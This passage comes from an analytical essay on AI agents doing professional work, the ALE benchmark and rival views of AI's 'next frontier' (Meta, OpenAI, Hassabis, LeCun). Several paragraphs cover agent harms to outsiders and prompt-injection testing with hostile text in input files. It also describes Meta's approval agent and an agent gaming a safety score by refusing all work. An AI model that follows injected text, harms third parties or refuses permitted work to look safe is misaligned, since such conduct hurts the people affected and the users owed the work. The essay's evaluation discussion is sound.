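The example supports treating safety as part of economic value. Failures cost money, and the loss term in the net-saving formula already subtracts that cost. On this view, a company has its own reasons to pay for protection and can compare the price of another check with the losses it would prevent. A benchmark could also include these losses by estimating the cost of each failure, though the estimates would be rough for rare, very large losses.

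This approach works less well when other people bear the loss. Suppose agent A never pays the fraudster but reveals the bank details of 300 self-employed builders. The builders may lose money and spend weeks sorting out the damage, while the firm loses nothing. In the firm's accounts, A is then worth $96,000 and is the better agent. Similarly, the business score in the sepsis task improves whenever the program sends a patient home, even if the patient then dies.

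Fines and lawsuits can shift some of these losses back to the company, but only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the agent, and the company can afford to pay. They also require putting a price on every harm, including a death, and many people would reject the idea that a large enough saving could justify a preventable death.

The alternative is to make safety a separate requirement that an agent must meet however much money it saves, just as a building must meet fire regulations even if tenants would accept a cheaper building that didn't. This protects outsiders better, but someone has to decide how strict the requirement should be, and a very strict one could exclude agents that would do more good than harm. An agent could also meet the requirement by refusing all work, so a safety score means little without a measure of completed work.

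The two approaches lead to much the same decisions when the losses fall on the company. A separate requirement seems better for harm to outsiders, because the company's savings don't compensate them. Srinivasan and colleagues report safety and business results as two scores, and ALE could do something similar. Its designers could put hostile text in some input files, check the existing session logs for forbidden actions and publish the number of violations next to the pass rate.

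## Whether this is the next frontier: Meta's course and rival answers

A "next frontier" could be the next ability that AI systems gain, the research problem most worth working on, or the next large market. These don't always coincide. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, it had a new ability that hardly anyone wanted to pay for.

### What would show the claim wrong

Song's quoted words are too vague to be a forecast about abilities. As a forecast, the claim would be that agents will become dependable at professional work before AI makes its next big advance of another kind. That would be wrong if AI systems were running whole research programmes by themselves while agents still failed most accounting and engineering projects. It would also be wrong if agents had already mastered professional work, because that advance would no longer be next.

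Song's words fit the research sense best, because she told Chow what she wants agents to become and her group had just built a test to steer other people's work. In this sense, the claim would be wrong if agents got better at professional work whenever the underlying models improved, so that research aimed at such work made little difference. Researchers could check this by giving two copies of a model equal amounts of extra training, one on projects from many professions and the other on general reasoning, and then testing both on professions that neither had seen. If the second copy did as well as the first, the research effort should go elsewhere.

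*Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's announcement of its newest large models, makes a much looser comparison. Meta plotted scores on the kinds of tasks it had targeted late in training against scores on tasks it hadn't. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, predicted. Meta attributes this to the newer model's larger and stronger base, which it says helps later training carry over to unfamiliar work. If so, general improvement and targeted training reinforce each other, which only partly supports Song's view. But two models are too few to separate the effect of the base from everything else Meta changed.

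If "next frontier" is a claim about markets, it would mean that customers will soon spend heavily on agents for many professions. It would be wrong if spending stayed concentrated in programming, or if people mostly paid for something else, such as personal assistants, which Meta has chosen to build.

### Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025) that Meta wants everyone to have a superintelligence that helps them achieve their own goals. The letter doesn't define superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. He contrasted Meta's aim with that of others in the industry who want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". He named no company, but "all valuable work" recalls the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

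Neither Song nor Zuckerberg, in his letter, wants AI to replace people, but they agree much less about what AI is for. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, while Agents' Last Exam (ALE) consists of professional projects done in software. The agents Song described would help a bookkeeper get through her invoices, whereas Zuckerberg's letter focuses more on her life outside work.

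The letter also objects to central control, which Song's remarks to Chow don't address. An agent that does economically valuable work would get the same score on ALE whether it belonged to the bookkeeper, her employer or an AI company.

A year later, Zuckerberg gave paid work a larger place in *The Future is for Everyone*. "Invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence," he wrote, and he predicted that employment would grow over time. He wants personal agents to help with careers and finances as well as health and hobbies. He also expects that people will start businesses without raising money or building large teams.

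This last idea brings Zuckerberg close to Song's view, but it makes invention hard to distinguish from automation. If a furniture maker opens a shop with agents as her bookkeeper and web designer, she has created a business that might not have existed otherwise, but the agents are also doing work she might have paid two people to do. Meta's own plan to have AI take over much of its employees' work fits his published philosophy even less well.

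### Meta's agents and models in 2026

Zuckerberg told Meta employees at a town hall on 2 July that executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code when they planned the company's reorganisation in January and February. He admitted that agents had improved more slowly than he expected and said that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", according to *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

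A week after the town hall, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg said the focus was on "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost" (Fortune, 2026). Multimodal models handle images and other media as well as text. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the new model 232 points above its predecessor on GDPval-AA, the automatically judged test of office work, which means the judge would prefer the new model's work about four times in five. Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard.

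On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the US. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It can send emails, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate. Meta's *Introducing Muse* also mentions selling a car for more and lowering a bill. Most of what people need is free, and heavier users can subscribe.

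Benchmarks of professional work barely cover such errands, because people usually do them for themselves, unpaid. Some have an obvious cash value to the user, but that value can overstate the gain to the economy. If Muse persuades a phone company to charge a household $30 less a month, the household gains $360 a year and the phone company loses the same amount. The economy gains only the time the household would have spent on the phone.

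Muse also has all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two treats as dangerous together. In line with the rule, a separate agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and the user approves sensitive actions such as purchases.

The Muse Wonder models followed on 12 October, and Meta claimed state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agent tasks. In the announcement, Meta cited evaluations in law, finance and health, including a test in which models draft legal documents from source material. Meta was thus moving towards the kind of work Song had talked about, though it had already let her group go.

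Meta's own comparison supports about half of that claim. Muse Wonder and its stronger version, Full, came first on seven of 14 measures, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first on six, according to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a review on a Korean forum for AI developers. Full achieved most of Meta's wins, but only people who paid at least $50 a month for Meta's coding product could use it. The standard version, which developers can build into their own software, beat all three competing models on only four measures.

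Some of Meta's winning margins are also uncertain. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, Meta reported 57.5% for Full, but the official leaderboard listed 53.1%. That score was less than two points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta's lead in long-term memory comes from an internal test.

The standard version did less well in independent tests, scoring 44 on a broad index of model ability at $6.95 per task (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Meta's launch table gave Full 56 points, but on an older version of the index with different tests, so that score can't be compared with the 44. Knowledge work makes up only a quarter of the index. On ALE, Muse Wonder was only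 about seven points behind the leader.

Muse Ember, a small model that Meta released by early November, may matter more for a mass-market agent. It scored 36 on the same index for $0.14 per task, about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests work in business software, both models scored about 68%.

Running costs matter little when a professional has to check the result, but they could decide whether a personal agent is worth using. Suppose booking a table saves someone five minutes, which they value at $2. An agent that costs $6.95 would lose them money, while one that costs 14 cents would leave a gain of $1.86. Real bookings are probably much easier than the index's tasks and would cost both models less, but the ratio between their costs matters to a company that wants to offer agents to billions of people, mostly for free.

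### Spending and revenue

Meta is projected to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about a fifth of the total for the largest technology companies. Meta's shares fell when the company reported second-quarter results in July, because costs were rising and its revenue forecast disappointed investors, according to The Irish Times' *Meta shares tumble as Mark Zuckerberg tries to sell his vision* (2026). Zuckerberg defended the spending by saying AI was accelerating every major part of the core business, and pointed to better advertising and content recommendations.

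Those improvements are economically valuable to Meta, but they come from systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see, not from agents that do people's work. Meta's launch announcements for Muse and Muse Wonder include no revenue figures, so it is unclear how much agents contribute.

In December 2025, Meta announced a deal to acquire Manus, an agent company whose sales give some idea of what an agent business could earn. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after its launch. That was fast growth, but the sum is less than 0.1% of Meta's projected spending on infrastructure.

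Its customers were paying for an agent that had failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. They presumably used it for easier work, so growing sales of agents are weak evidence that agents can do most professional projects.

### AI that does AI research

OpenAI has put much of its effort into automating AI research. In "Research acceleration", published in September 2026, it said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The argument for this priority is that faster AI research would also improve agents for every other profession.

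"Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", which OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the increase could come from a better sense of what agents can do. The increase could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers now give them harder tasks within the same range of hours.

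This answer conflicts with Song's on priorities. If automated researchers are close, recruiting toolmakers and radiologists to write thousands of benchmark tasks may be a slow way to improve agents. But an automated researcher would still need to test whether a new agent can design a mould, and text from the internet won't always provide a way to do that. A benchmark with checked reference answers would be useful to both human and automated researchers.

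The two answers also overlap, because AI research is paid work. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but it could otherwise sell that computing capacity to customers. Agents that earn back such costs are already doing economically valuable work, as Song describes it, in one field.

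### The full range of human abilities

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, aims to build artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" in October 2026 that he expects it within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

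An agent could pass every task in ALE and still fail this test, since work such as mould simulations and legal fees doesn't require new ideas about gravity. General relativity would also have looked worthless by most of today's measures, because no client in 1915 would have paid much for it and no professional's finished projects resembled it. Satellite navigation now depends on it, since without relativistic corrections the errors would grow by kilometres a day. A benchmark built from existing jobs is bound to miss discoveries like this.

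However, a system with every human cognitive ability could do the work in ALE, given the right training and tools. Hassabis's goal therefore includes most of Song's, and he and Song disagree mainly about which comes first. If he is right about the timing, professional agents might be a separate frontier for only a few years.

The evidence so far fits both of them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate on the current version of ALE, which suggests a company pursuing general ability can also lead in professional work. But agents' abilities are still uneven, and a system with the full range of human abilities would also have to learn on the job as people do, which would make it much more useful to an employer.

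### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start a company. He thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, because text contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching and acting. In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), he proposed building agents around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. The model should predict that a cup pushed off a table will fall, but it need not predict the shape of every fragment.

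V-JEPA 2, a system that LeCun and his colleagues at Meta described in 2025, is an early version. They trained it on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict an abstract description of what was missing. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of an arm's movements. To act, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

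V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time, using robots in two laboratories that were not in its training data. This was impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, and a robot that could do a plumber's job is still a long way off.

LeCun's answer conflicts with Song's if agents built on language models turn out to need LeCun's kind of physical understanding for professional work. ALE provides little evidence of that so far. In the mould task, for instance, the simulation program calculates the physics. Language-model agents have also kept improving on the benchmark as a whole. An agent may still need better physical judgement to notice that a simulation has produced an impossible result.

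Both answers could easily be right about work done away from a computer. ALE leaves out nursing, roofing and most other manual work, so an agent could pass it without being able to lift a patient or fix a gutter. A great deal of economically valuable work will remain beyond what agents can do until robots improve, whether by LeCun's method or another.

### Whether agents have already crossed it

In programming, economically valuable agents were no longer the next frontier, at least commercially, when Song gave her interview. Customers were already spending billions of dollars on them.

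But the claim in Chow's article was about many real-world fields, so success in one isn't enough to confirm it. Agents' scores still differ widely between professions, and few firms outside software had noticed any gain in productivity by early 2026. Even AI companies find agents good at some technical jobs and poor at others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks in writing code to serve its models to users.

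Meta's disappointment with agents is a reason not to assume that their success in programming will quickly extend to other work. It is imperfect evidence, because much of Meta's own work is programming. The disappointment may partly reflect how much of a software company's work is deciding what to build and dealing with what breaks.

Agents may lag in other professions because developers started with programming. If so, better training and tests like ALE should help them catch up. Or they may lag because work in those professions is harder to check than code. If checking is the main obstacle, agents could pass far more of ALE's legal tasks and still save lawyers little time, and the most valuable research would be on making agents' work easier to verify.
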